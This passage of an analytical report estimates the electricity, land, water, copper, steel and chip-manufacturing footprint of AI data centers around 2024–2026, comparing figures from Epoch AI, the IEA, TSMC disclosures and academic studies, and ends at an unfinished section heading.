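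1. Analysts estimated that TSMC could package about 327,000 wafers (discs of silicon) in 2024, and that Nvidia used about 158,000 of them.
2. About 43,000 of Nvidia's wafers went to Blackwell chips. The other 115,000, at 29 chips each, would make 3.3 million Hopper chips.
3. Similar sums for Nvidia's other chips and for those of its competitor AMD, multiplied by rated power, give 3.8 GW over the two years.
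4. Nvidia and AMD used 57% of the packaging capacity. If the other 43% produced chips with the same power per wafer, the total is 6.7 GW.
5. Adding 79% for the rest of the server gives 12.0 GW.
6. Multiplying by a utilization of 65% and a PUE of 1.2 gives an average draw of 9.4 GW, or 82 TWh over a year.

Step 4 adds the most uncertainty, because little is known about the power use of the custom chips, such as Google's, that take up much of the remaining capacity. Leaving out that step reduces the result to 5.3 GW, or 46 TWh. Varying utilization from 55% to 75% and PUE from 1.1 to 1.3 changes the result by about a quarter in either direction. The wafer counts come from analysts' proprietary models, and de Vries-Gao calls using them a last resort.

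Epoch AI later found that four designers of AI chips took more than 90% of this packaging capacity in 2025, so the method can reasonably treat nearly all of it as AI hardware. But this finding does not show that Google's chips draw as much power per wafer as Nvidia's.

De Vries-Gao assumed that TSMC would double its capacity again in 2025 and projected that AI would draw an average of 23 GW by the end of that year. Epoch AI's 30 GW estimate is for capacity. At 65% utilization, an average draw of 23 GW implies about 35 GW of capacity, 5 GW more than Epoch AI's estimate. Part of the difference could be chips that TSMC had packaged but that were still unsold.

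### Listing sites and reading company reports

Estimates based on chips cannot show where the electricity is used. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) inventories 9,946 data centers and estimates that the AI-oriented ones had 13.8 GW of capacity in 2024. The United States had 9.2 GW of this, with the most in Texas and Virginia.

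Their formula allows for new sites filling up gradually:

Electricity = 8,760 hours × power × share of the project completed × ramp-up × load factor × PUE

The load factor is the utilization rate, and the formula leaves out PUE when the power figure already covers the whole facility. If a type of site takes three years to fill, for example, the ramp-up term counts a third of its load in the year it opens and two-thirds in the next. Simply multiplying capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year would badly overstate consumption because so many sites are new.

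The hardest part was deciding which data centers were AI-oriented. The researchers found 451 candidates with some public evidence of AI use, but only 181 had specific enough evidence. They trained a statistical model on features such as power capacity, cooling and power per rack to identify similar sites, and gave borderline ones partial weight. Their 90% range for 2024 emissions extends only about 4% on either side of the estimate, but it excludes uncertainty about which sites are AI-oriented, so the true margin of error is surely larger.

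Companies could remove much of this uncertainty, but they rarely report AI's electricity use separately. Google researchers disclosed that machine learning accounted for 10–15% of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021. Google has since called the distinction between AI and other computing "not meaningful", and de Vries-Gao notes that Google and Microsoft now report, at best, combined figures for all their data centers.

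OpenAI has disclosed more than most AI companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reported data center capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. These figures seem to exclude the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add around 25%. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW, comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor that may not be neutral.

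### From 30 GW to 155 TWh

Running 30 GW continuously for a year would use 263 TWh, 70% more than the IEA's figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centers in 2025. Much of this difference comes from comparing year-end capacity with consumption over the whole year.

The 30 GW covers every chip sold by the end of December. Ostrovsky reports that data center power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. If the total grew from 15 to 30 GW at a constant percentage rate during 2025, it averaged 21.6 GW. Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI considers delays of one and two quarters between sale and operation. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running with a one-quarter delay and about 12 million with a two-quarter delay. Utilization of 60–80% lowers the total further. That range already allows for chips that use less than their rated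 power, so subtracting for that separately would count it twice.

| Calculation | Power | Energy over a year |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold by the end of 2025, at full power | 30 GW | 263 TWh |
| Average over 2025, if the total doubled during the year | 21.6 GW | 190 TWh |
| With one quarter between sale and operation | 18.2 GW | 159 TWh |
| With average draw at 70% of capacity | 12.7 GW | 112 TWh |

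The corrected figure is well below the IEA's. It would be 96 TWh at 60% utilization and 128 TWh at 80%. Even with 80% utilization and no delay, the total would be only 152 TWh. De Vries-Gao's projection implies a similar total. If average draw rose steadily from 9.4 to 23 GW during 2025, consumption was about 133 TWh with no delay and 106 TWh with a delay of one quarter.

One likely reason is that the IEA's category is a type of building, whereas Epoch AI and de Vries-Gao count a type of chip. The total for an AI-focused data center includes electricity used by storage and by ordinary servers that do other work. But the category leaves out AI chips in general-purpose data centers, which lowers the IEA's figure, so the definition alone doesn't prove that the figure should be higher.

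Estimates for 2024 show the same pattern, though. VU Amsterdam reports that AI applications used 15–20% of data center electricity, or 62 to 83 TWh, compared with the IEA's implied 103 TWh for AI-focused sites. Xie and colleagues estimated emissions of 20.4 million tonnes. If AI had used 103 TWh, that would be less than 200 grams per kilowatt-hour, well below the US grid average. Since they place two-thirds of the capacity in the United States, their electricity total was probably below the IEA's too.

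The growth rates also fit this explanation. The IEA estimates that AI-focused sites used 50% more electricity in 2025, while the power needs of AI data centers have been doubling. Growth would be slower at the IEA's sites if they included a good deal of conventional computing, which is growing more slowly. But the delay between buying chips and running them would also slow the growth in consumption.

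Any of these differences could come from an error in the number of chips. If Epoch AI's count were too low by a factor of 1.5, the 112 TWh would become 168 TWh. AI computing probably used between 100 and 155 TWh in 2025. The IEA's figure is near the top of that range because it covers whole sites.

### Official surveys

Better official data would narrow this range. In March 2026 the EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies, with web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center. The pilots test the questionnaire and cannot produce a national total, because companies can decline to answer, and those that do answer can report on only one of their sites.

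In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) announced that the EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, had told two senators that the agency plans a mandatory survey. The EIA first intends to run a second round of pilots in at least three more states. The deadline for the initial pilots is the end of September 2026, according to the Institute for Energy Research. The mandatory survey also has to go through a public comment period, so national results are unlikely before 2027.

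The planned questions address several problems with current estimates. They cover annual consumption, so nobody would need to assume utilization. They also cover electricity that sites generate themselves, which grid meters miss, and the type of data center, which could let analysts rely on operators' reports instead of inferring which sites are AI-focused. *Information is Power* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) recommends that Congress require such reporting, and argues that without it grid operators have to make conservative and costly plans.

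The European Union moved sooner, making energy disclosure mandatory for data centers in 2024, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. The EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose the energy used in training. De Vries-Gao expects this disclosure to be of limited help, because inference already accounted for most of Google's AI electricity in 2019–2021 and has probably grown since.

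### Ireland's meters

Ireland comes closest to measuring data center electricity directly. The Central Statistics Office (CSO) adds up meter readings from the country's data centers and publishes quarterly totals going back to 2015, so its figures don't depend on an assumed utilization rate, PUE or number of servers. In 2025, data centers used 7,663 GWh, or 23% of Ireland's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015. In the last quarter of the year they used 1,991 GWh, an average draw of about 0.9 GW.

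The remaining uncertainty is which customers to count as data centers. The meter records do not label them, so the CSO searches for the names of known operators, reads industry reports and checks customers that use a lot of electricity. It probably finds nearly all the large sites this way but could miss a server room in an office building. The CSO published the 2025 figures in July 2026, a long delay for an industry that can double its power needs in a year.

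The CSO's series also covers all computing, with no separate figure for AI. Electricity consumption by data centers in Ireland grew by 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in both 2024 and 2025. This growth slowed while companies elsewhere were building AI data centers at record speed, so anyone using the Irish data to track AI would have wrongly concluded that the boom was fading.

Electricity meters record where companies run their computers, which can be far from the people who use the results. A data center in Dublin may process requests from Germany, while an Irish company's requests may go to Virginia, where data centers use more than a quarter of the electricity. Data centers' 23% share of Ireland's electricity is therefore not evidence that Irish firms use more AI than firms in the rest of Europe, where the average share is 1.6%. An economist comparing AI use with productivity in a particular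 country would need to know where the requests come from, which meters don't record.

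## Measuring land, water and building materials

Builders clear land and put up steel long before a data center draws much power. Water utilities record how much water a site takes, and metal companies estimate how much copper they sell to data centers. Any of these quantities could help track AI if it rose and fell with computing and added information that an electricity estimate lacks, but most don't meet both conditions.

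### Land

Epoch AI measured the land area of three AI campuses by tracing the cleared ground by hand in Sentinel-2 images, using a tool that calculates the area inside an outline. It checked older images to see what land the builders had cleared just before construction. It included substations next to the site but left out power plants farther away. The results mostly agree with published figures. For Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, a construction partner described a site five miles by one, or about 13 square kilometers, but Epoch AI measured 11 because the site is missing a piece on its western edge.

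| Site | Main buildings (sq km) | Whole campus (sq km) | Facility power (MW) | MW per sq km of campus | MW per sq km of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 0.073 | 0.39 | 300 | 770 | 4,100 |
| Stargate, Abilene | 0.36 | 3.5 | 1,176 | 340 | 3,300 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Not yet known | 11 | Under construction | | |

The power figure for Abilene is eight buildings at 147 MW each, and the figure for Colossus is its published capacity. Colossus has more than twice as much power per square kilometer of campus as Abilene. Even at 200 MW, the lowest estimate for Colossus, its power density would be about 50% higher than Abilene's. Hyperion would have 3.7 GW at Abilene's density and 8.5 GW at Colossus's, so its area alone is a poor guide to how much power it will use.

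The two sites are much closer when comparing only their main buildings, which cover 19% of the campus at Colossus and 10% at Abilene, where the rest includes energy and cooling equipment. Developers may also hold land for buildings they never finish, as may happen at Crusoe's Goodnight site. A site that generates its own power also needs room for extra generators. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power takes 30–70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand.

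Rising power density is a problem for building area, as it is for other measures based on floor space. The IEA estimates that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. The power density of whole buildings rises more slowly, because more powerful racks need more cooling and electrical equipment around them.

National figures for data center floor space grow more slowly than computing. Nucor's *Earnings Call Transcript* cites a Dodge Construction Network forecast of 60 million square feet of US data center construction in 2025, 30% more than in 2024. *Nucor targets ‘white hot’ data center boom* (Miller, 2025) reports the same figure as a forecast for 2026. Power requirements for AI data centers were roughly doubling each year at the time. The growth rates differ partly because Dodge counts every kind of data center and partly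 because the new buildings are denser.

Land data are most useful as an early sign of data center construction. At Abilene, builders started clearing ground 16 months before Epoch AI counted the first building as operating. After that, campus area doesn't show how much of the site is operating, because it is 3.5 square kilometers whether one building is running or all eight.

### How data centers use water

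Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source, and consumption is the part that doesn't go back, usually because it evaporates. Data centers consume water directly, through cooling, and indirectly, through the power plants that supply them. A figure for the liters a data center "uses" could therefore refer to withdrawal, direct consumption or indirect consumption.

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) explains how the cooling system determines direct water use. Air or liquid carries heat away from the chips and passes it, usually through a second loop of water, to equipment outdoors. An ordinary cooling tower sprays warm water into moving air, and some of the water evaporates. The operator has to replace this water, and also drain and replace some of what remains because minerals build up in it. A dry cooler works more like a car radiator, with fans that blow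 outside air over sealed pipes, and the system needs hardly any more water once it is full.

A data center with "closed-loop cooling" can still consume water. The liquid that touches the servers can circulate in a sealed loop while a cooling tower outside evaporates water to remove the heat. Some towers also keep their own liquid sealed in pipes but spray water over the pipes.

WUE (water usage effectiveness) is the number of liters a data center uses for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of computing energy. Total water consumption is then:

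Water = computing energy × WUE + computing energy × PUE × water consumed per kWh generated

The table covers one megawatt of computing equipment running at full power all year, which uses 8.76 million kWh. Among the US studies that Masanet reviewed, the highest national-average WUE for 2030 is 2.5, with a PUE of 1.75, assuming mostly air-cooled computers and evaporative cooling. The lowest is 0.22, with a PUE of 1.04, assuming a large shift to advanced liquid cooling. The table adds a dry-cooled site with an assumed PUE of 1.4, since dry cooling has usually needed more electricity. Every row assumes that power plants consume 1.11 liters of water per kWh, the lowest national figure in the review.

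| Cooling for 1 MW of computing | Direct (million liters a year) | At power plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative (WUE 2.5, PUE 1.75) | 21.9 | 17.0 | 38.9 |
| Mostly advanced liquid cooling (WUE 0.22, PUE 1.04) | 1.9 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Dry (WUE near 0, PUE 1.4) | Near 0 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

The evaporative figure, a WUE of 2.5, is close to a physical maximum. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat, and with a PUE of 1.75, the site produces 1.75 kWh of heat for every kWh of computing. Removing all that heat by evaporation would take about 2.6 liters of water for each kWh. The site therefore relies on evaporation for nearly all its cooling, year-round.

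A cooler climate can greatly reduce direct water use with the same equipment. If outside air alone could provide the cooling for 70% of the year, the same megawatt would directly evaporate about 6.6 million liters instead of 21.9 million. Dry cooling also depends on the climate, but newer AI hardware makes climate less of a constraint. Masanet calculates that if chips can run on liquid at 45°C, a dry cooler can supply it whenever the outside air is below about 40°C, which is most of the time in most places. Older equipment needs colder liquid, so a dry-cooled site in a desert would have to run electric chillers on many days.

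The initial fill of the loops takes little water. Masanet estimates 0.5 to 1.5 million liters for the main cooling loop of a 100 MW data center, or up to 15,000 liters per megawatt. The evaporative site in the table uses four times that in a day.

### National water estimates

Studies differ most on the water consumed at power plants. If the table used 7.6 liters per kWh, the highest figure in Masanet's review, the dry-cooled site would consume 93 million liters instead of 13.6 million. The 7.6-liter figure traces back to power plant data from 1995–2000.

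Hydropower causes much of the difference, because water evaporates from reservoirs and analysts have to decide how much of that loss to attribute to electricity. One US source gives 84 liters per kWh if analysts attribute all the evaporation to hydropower. It gives 4.3 liters if they subtract what would have evaporated without the dam and divide the rest among all the reservoir's uses, such as irrigation and flood control.

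Masanet combined the highest and lowest published assumptions to see how far estimates of US data centers' water consumption in 2030 could diverge. The results differ by a factor of 24, from about 0.4 trillion to 9.7 trillion liters. The electricity forecasts behind them differ by only a factor of two, so assumptions about cooling and power plants account for a factor of nearly 12. An analyst could therefore infer very little about the data centers' water consumption from their exact electricity use, or vice versa.

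*Water–Energy–Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters of water directly in 2023, and about 12 times as much indirectly. Masanet's lowest combination for 2030 also gives 66 billion liters of direct consumption, even though computing equipment alone would use 295 TWh in that scenario, compared with 176 TWh for entire data centers in 2023. Direct water use could therefore stay flat while AI grows rapidly.

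*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers' direct water consumption will rise to 60 to 110 billion gallons in 2030, or roughly 230 to 420 billion liters. The estimate is based on the sustainability reports of 12 large operators and assumes that water use per unit of computing energy stays at its 2024 level. Operators' own figures are a better starting point than a national average borrowed from an older study. But assuming constant water intensity is pessimistic if AI sites are moving to dry cooling, and the total could halve in the scenario where intensity falls by 10% a year.

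Even when companies report water usage effectiveness (WUE), the figures are hard to compare. The international standard for WUE has one category that counts all the water entering a site and another that subtracts some of the water leaving it for reuse. Han and colleagues find that data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, so a site that takes in 2 liters per kWh would consume about 1.5, and a company could report either number as its water use. Researchers have also paid less attention to water than to power. Huang and colleagues used language models to classify thousands of studies and found that only 25% of the water-related papers on data centers measured direct water use, while 71% of the energy-related ones measured direct energy use.

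### The hottest day of the year

A data center's effect on a local water system depends on its peak daily use as well as its annual total, because the utility has to build pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. Han and colleagues project that data centers will account for only 0.6–1.1% of withdrawals from US public water systems in 2030. But data centers with evaporative cooling need most of their water in hot weather, and their peak daily use is often six times their daily average and sometimes more than ten times. A site that averages 1 million gallons a day could need 6 million on the hottest day. One data center requested that much in Newton County, Georgia, where a representative of the county's water authority said they didn't have the water.

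Han and colleagues estimate that US data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if water intensity stays at its 2024 level. For comparison, New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. The estimate falls to 227 to 604 million if intensity declines by 10% a year. Operators rarely disclose their peak demand, so the researchers set the ratio of peak to average use from government records, utility data and planning documents. An error in that ratio would change the estimate proportionally.

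In *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) compare individual sites with the utilities that serve them. They divide the water a data center evaporates on its peak day by the most its utility can deliver in a day. Across ten US sites, the ratio ranges from 0.2% to 134%, so one site would need more than its utility's entire capacity. The effect on rivers also varies widely. Withdrawing 14 million liters a day would take 0.05% of the water available from the Missouri River in a drought, but 104% of what is available from Arizona's Salt River. The study supports Han and colleagues' argument that peaks matter more than totals, but it isn't independent confirmation, because it relies on their work and shares an author with it.

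Water shortages can also limit computing. In Lebanon, Indiana, a Meta campus may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, when the utility can supply its full 8 million gallons a day. An operator that can't get enough water can switch to dry cooling, but then needs more electricity. At one company's planned campuses in Louisiana, evaporative cooling would reduce electricity demand during summer peaks by 25–35% compared with dry cooling. So the same amount of computing could use a lot of water and less electricity, or almost no water and more electricity.

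Direct water use is a poor measure of AI computing. The newest AI hardware is the best suited to dry cooling, so a company could install far more of it while using less water. Water use also rises in hot summers, even if the company adds no chips.

### Copper

Data centers use copper to distribute power and in cooling equipment. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates how much a new data center needs per megawatt, using interviews and the copper content of each type of equipment. It estimates 39 metric tons for AI training sites, 36 for large general-purpose cloud sites, 32 for smaller company-owned or leased sites, and 21 for cryptocurrency mines. The estimate for Chinese AI training sites is 47 because their operators often install two of everything. The study's funders include several copper mining companies, which benefit from high demand forecasts, and Google, which buys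 a lot of data center equipment.

Other estimates vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* gives 27 tons per megawatt from a study of a data center that Microsoft built in Chicago in 2009, and 66 tons from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, which included replacements over the building's life. S&P Global (2024) reported that analysts at the bank Macquarie expected only 4.2 tons, partly because fiber-optic cables were replacing copper ones. Some of these figures measure different things, but a 16-fold range is still too wide for anyone to estimate a site's power from its copper.

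Copper use is also a poor way to distinguish AI from other computing. By S&P Global's figures, an AI training site needs only 8% more copper per megawatt than an ordinary cloud data center. To estimate AI's share of copper demand, the company forecasts how many megawatts of each type of data center will open and multiplies by the tons of copper per megawatt. Its scenarios for data centers' copper use in 2040 range from 1.7 to 2.7 million tons. They all assume the same copper per megawatt, so the whole range comes from different forecasts of power capacity. The copper forecast therefore adds no evidence of AI's growth beyond the capacity forecast.

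Much of the copper used for data centers is outside the facilities. Wood Mackenzie's *Data centre metals demand isn’t an asset story. It’s a grid story* (2026) estimates that total metal use is three to four times what the facility contains, once on-site power and grid upgrades are included. *Mineral demand from AI data centers* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models 20 materials and also finds that bulk infrastructure drives most of the demand. According to Metal Radar's *Critical mineral demand from AI data centers*, that model puts 64% of the copper in the grid. Any method of attributing part of a new power line to AI is somewhat arbitrary. S&P Global assigns data centers a share of grid copper in proportion to their electricity use, although most of them connect directly to high-voltage lines, which contain more aluminum than copper.

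These estimates lead to quite different totals. S&P Global says data centers and their power supply used 1.1 million tons of copper in 2025, about 4% of world demand. FP Analytics (2025) cites an IEA estimate of 512,000 tons in 2030, or about 2%. The IEA expects data centers to have a larger effect on gallium, a metal used in power converters, raising world demand by up to 11%.

Data centers will probably need less copper per megawatt in the future. The research firm CRU forecasts that distributing power inside them at 800 volts of direct current could reduce their copper needs by around 45% (Adio, 2026). That would bring an AI training site down from 39 tons per megawatt to about 21, the same as a cryptocurrency mine today. Wood Mackenzie expects annual copper use inside data centers to peak in the early 2030s and then decline by 2–3% a year while computing keeps growing.

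### Steel, concrete and transformers

The best available figure for steel comes from Nucor, which sells it. Nucor says that data centers need 3,500 tons for every 250,000 square feet, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Nucor Has High Hopes for Data Center Business*. At that rate, each 484,960-square-foot building at Abilene would contain about 6,800 tons, or 46 tons per megawatt of facility power. A building of the same size with a tenth of the power would need about 460 tons per megawatt. Steel therefore tracks floor space and shares its weakness as a measure of computing.

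National steel sales are even less informative because data centers are a small part of the market. Argus Media reported that US nonresidential construction was 1.5% lower in August 2025 than a year earlier, and that steel buyers described most construction other than data centers as weak. Total steel demand could therefore fall even during an AI construction boom.

Hebert (2025), in *Data Center Market Analysis*, estimated for the US cement industry that data centers would use 247,000 metric tons of cement in 2025, less than 1% of national consumption. Hebert started with government figures for construction spending and assumed that each dollar spent on a data center buys about two-thirds as much cement as one spent on an ordinary office, because much more of a data center's budget goes to electrical and cooling systems. Dividing the total by Dodge's 60 million square feet gives about 4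 kilograms of cement per square foot, which would be roughly 14 tons per megawatt at Abilene's density. The concrete would weigh several times more, since cement is only the binder.

Bloomberg Government's *The Data Center Surge Has a Hidden Source of Carbon Emissions* (2026) cites a forecast by the environmental group RMI that data center expansion will use 2 million tons of cement through 2030. This is roughly 400,000 tons a year, which is plausible given Hebert's forecast of 330,000 tons for 2027. But Hebert's forecast is calculated from spending, so it can't be used as an independent check on spending. It also doesn't separate AI data centers from others.

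For transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, analysts usually report how long buyers wait rather than how many each megawatt requires. Hebert puts the average wait at 40 to 80 weeks in 2022 and 120 to 130 weeks or more by mid-2025. A long wait can delay a data center that already has land and chips. But utilities and factories buy transformers too, so a new power line or a shortage of manufacturing capacity could lengthen the wait even if AI demand stayed the same.

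Another limitation of all these materials is that they are better evidence of how much capacity companies are adding than of how much they have. Builders buy them once, whereas chips consume electricity for as long as they run. If companies stopped building data centers tomorrow, their purchases of steel and copper would collapse while AI computing continued at its current level.

### Who learns something new

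Peak water demand adds the most information beyond what electricity data show. Two sites with the same power can need very different amounts of water on a hot day, and a town's water utility has to know how much a new site will need. Peak demand also helps in forecasting AI capacity, because a site with enough power but too little water may open late or run below full load.

Cleared land and new buildings give that forecaster an earlier signal than a meter can, though power permits and cooling equipment are better guides to the site's eventual size. Local planners need to know how much land a site uses, because a campus can take up ten times the area of its computer buildings.

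Copper and steel estimates are mainly useful to mining companies, manufacturers and grid planners deciding how much to produce or build. These estimates currently add almost nothing to measurements of AI computing, because analysts calculate them from megawatts, floor space or spending. Delivery records for transformers or switchgear at named AI sites would be more useful, since they could show whether a planned data center was getting the equipment it needs to open.

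## Measuring chip factories

AI data centers get nearly all their chips from a small number of factories, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea. Counting what those factories produce could cover more of the world than looking for data centers one at a time. But the companies that run these factories also make chips for phones, computers and cars, so most of the electricity and water they use goes to making other products.

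### From a silicon wafer to an AI server

Factories make logic chips, which do the calculating, on silicon wafers 300 millimeters across. They shine light through a mask to print a pattern, add or remove material, and repeat this for dozens of layers. They then cut the wafer into rectangular dies. Leading AI chips use dies made with the 3 nm and 5 nm families of manufacturing processes. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for these advanced wafers.

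High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of vertically connected stacks of memory dies, supplies data to the logic dies at the speed they need. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM. TSMC then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring using CoWoS, the packaging process in de Vries-Gao's count. Server makers mount the finished packages on circuit boards and assemble them into racks.

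Epoch AI estimates how much of each component went to the four largest US designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Component | What outsiders can measure | Share used by the four designers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC's revenue by process, electricity, water | About 10% |
| HBM | Makers' revenue and market shares | About 90% by value |
| CoWoS packaging | Analysts' estimates of wafers per month | About 87% |

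Satellite images can show a factory's floor area and construction progress, but the building looks much the same whether it makes AI chips or phone chips. Orders for manufacturing machines are better evidence of what a factory will be able to make, though they don't show who will buy the chips.

### What the chipmakers disclose

TSMC used 28.8 TWh of electricity in 2025, 13% more than in 2024, according to its *2025 Climate and Nature Report*. Its *2025 Sustainability Report* gives the electricity used per mask layer, averaged over all its wafers. Dividing total electricity use by this figure gives a rough measure of output.

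| Year | Electricity (TWh) | kWh per mask layer | Implied output (million layers) | Water withdrawal (million cubic meters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18.1 | 25.9 | 698 | 82.8 |
| 2022 | 21.1 | 27.7 | 761 | 105.0 |
| 2023 | 23.2 | 40.5 | 573 | 113.6 |
| 2024 | 25.6 | 37.1 | 689 | 128.7 |
| 2025 | 28.8 | 34.7 | 829 | 149.9 |

In 2023, TSMC's output fell by about 25% while its electricity use rose by 10%. Chip factories have to keep their air clean and their machines ready even when they have few orders, so their electricity use depends heavily on how much plant and equipment they have. Anyone using TSMC's electricity use to track production would have missed the slump. Output was also a poor guide to AI demand, because it fell even though Nvidia couldn't get enough packaging to meet demand for its chips.

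TSMC's factories in Taiwan used about 25.8 TWh of electricity in 2025, calculated from the 2.94 TWh of renewable electricity that made up 11.4% of their total. That is about 9% of Taiwan's annual consumption of roughly 285 TWh.

The memory makers' disclosures are less helpful. Samsung Electronics' *Sustainability Report 2026* (2026) covers phones and appliances as well as chips. Samsung's purchased energy produced 15.0 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, based on the average emissions of local grids. At the emission factor TSMC uses for Taiwan, that would be about 32 TWh, but this is only a rough guide because most of Samsung's chip factories are in South Korea. The trend is more informative. The chip division's sales rose by 67% from 2023 to 2024, while these emissions rose by only 3%.

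SK hynix emphasizes how much water and energy it saves. Song (2026), in *SK hynix Saves 170,000 Metric Tons of Water Per Day*, reports that the company reused 54% more water than four years earlier. The increase could reflect better conservation, higher production or both. SK hynix also aims to save a cumulative 3,000 GWh of energy, which it could do even as its total consumption rises. Micron's most useful disclosure for tracking AI is its estimate of the HBM market's size, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

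### How much of TSMC's electricity goes into AI chips

TSMC doesn't publish the electricity it uses for AI chips, but Epoch AI's wafer counts make it possible to set rough limits for 2025.

1. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, such as $20,000 for 3 nm. This gives about 1.28 million 3 nm wafers and 2.17 million 5 nm wafers, or 3.45 million in total.
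2. If AI took 10% of these, it used about 345,000 wafers.
3. For a low estimate, assume that an advanced wafer has 80 mask layers and that each takes TSMC's average of 34.7 kWh. That is about 2,800 kWh per wafer, or 1.0 TWh for AI.
4. For a high estimate, assume that TSMC used all its electricity on advanced wafers and none on older ones. That is about 8,300 kWh per wafer, or 2.9 TWh for AI.

AI logic therefore accounted for roughly 3–10% of TSMC's electricity. The 3% figure is probably too low because advanced layers tend to take more energy than average ones, and the 10% figure is certainly too high because TSMC also makes many older chips. Epoch AI earlier estimated AI's share of advanced wafers at 12%, which would raise both figures by a fifth.

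Estimates of the electricity that TSMC's chips save their users provide a partial check. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute estimates that TSMC's products saved 188 TWh worldwide in 2025, with 36% of the savings coming from chips for high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and many other processors. TSMC reports savings of 11.8 kWh for every kWh used to make these chips. The savings are hard to verify, but the figures imply that TSMC used about 5.7 TWh to make chips in this category. Both estimates for AI fit within that total.

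Most of the remaining advanced wafers go into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. Epoch estimates that AI's use of TSMC's advanced wafers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, from about 160,000 to 345,000. Under the low and high methods, applied to both years, this growth accounts for 15% to 33% of the increase in TSMC's electricity use. A large rise in AI production can therefore be hard to see in the company's total electricity use.

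The same method gives the energy needed to make a single chip. The logic die in an H100 is 814 square millimeters, and about 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If 70% of them work and packaging ruins 3% of those, about 41 remain. Blackwell chips use two dies of similar size, so one wafer makes about 20 chips. Making the logic for each Blackwell chip takes between 140 and 410 kWh. At 2.5 kW of facility power per chip, running one at full load in a data center would use the same amount in two to seven days.

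Making an AI chip's memory probably takes more energy than making its logic. Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip, has eight stacks of 12 memory dies, with each die measuring about 11 by 11 millimeters. About 500 such dies fit on a wafer, so before allowing for defects, the chip needs 0.19 of a memory wafer, compared with 0.033 of a logic wafer. Even if a memory wafer takes half as much electricity to make as a logic wafer, the B300's memory would take almost three times as much as its logic.

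If that ratio held for all AI chips, making their logic and memory in 2025 would have taken roughly 4 to 11 TWh, compared with the 100 to 155 TWh that AI computing probably used that year. The assumption about memory wafers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but running the chips would still use far more electricity than making them.

TCAN, a Taiwanese climate group, wants TSMC to give the government and the state power company data on its capacity and its electricity use per unit of production. Such data for each manufacturing process would replace the most uncertain assumptions in this calculation, but it wouldn't distinguish AI chips from phone chips made on the same process.

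### How many data centers a month's output can fill

Wafers can also be converted into data center capacity:

Facility power = packaging wafers × chips per wafer × rated power per chip × 2.5

De Vries-Gao's figure of 29 Hopper chips per packaging wafer, at 700 watts each, gives 51 kW of facility power per wafer. Blackwell packages are larger, and adding up the areas of their dies and memory stacks suggests that about 14 fit on a wafer. That gives 35 kW per wafer for the 1,000-watt B200 and 49 kW for the 1,400-watt B300. So 10,000 packaging wafers a month would produce enough chips to fill 0.35 to 0.5 GW of data centers each month.

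The average for 2025 was lower, at 27 kW per wafer. The four designers used about 565,000 packaging wafers, and the power needed for all AI chips sold grew by about 15 GW, assuming it doubled to 30 GW. Custom chips such as Amazon's Trainium draw less power, and some Nvidia chips went unsold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, enough to fill 1.2 GW of data centers.

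Analysts estimate that TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will be able to package 90,000 to 110,000 a month at the end of 2026. The table uses the midpoints and assumes that the four designers keep the 84% share they had in late 2025.

| Chips on each wafer | kW per wafer | End of 2025 (GW per month) | End of 2026 (GW per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mix in 2025 | 27 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
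| All B200 | 35 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| All B300 | 49 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

At the end of 2025, TSMC could package enough chips in a month to more than fill the Abilene campus. Its capacity over all of 2026 would be enough for 23 GW at the 2025 average power per wafer, or 30 GW at 35 kW per wafer. AI's power requirements would need to grow by about 30 GW to double again, which looks possible in 2026 only if the average wafer supports more power than it did in 2025.

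Counting logic wafers gives a similar result. TSMC made about 325,000 advanced wafers a month in the last quarter of 2025. At 20 Blackwell chips per wafer, AI's 10% share would fill 1.6 to 2.3 GW of data centers a month. If AI companies could buy all of these wafers, and enough memory and packaging, they could fill 16 to 23 GW a month. They could therefore expand for some time by outbidding phone and PC makers, even if TSMC opened no more logic factories.

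### The bottleneck moves

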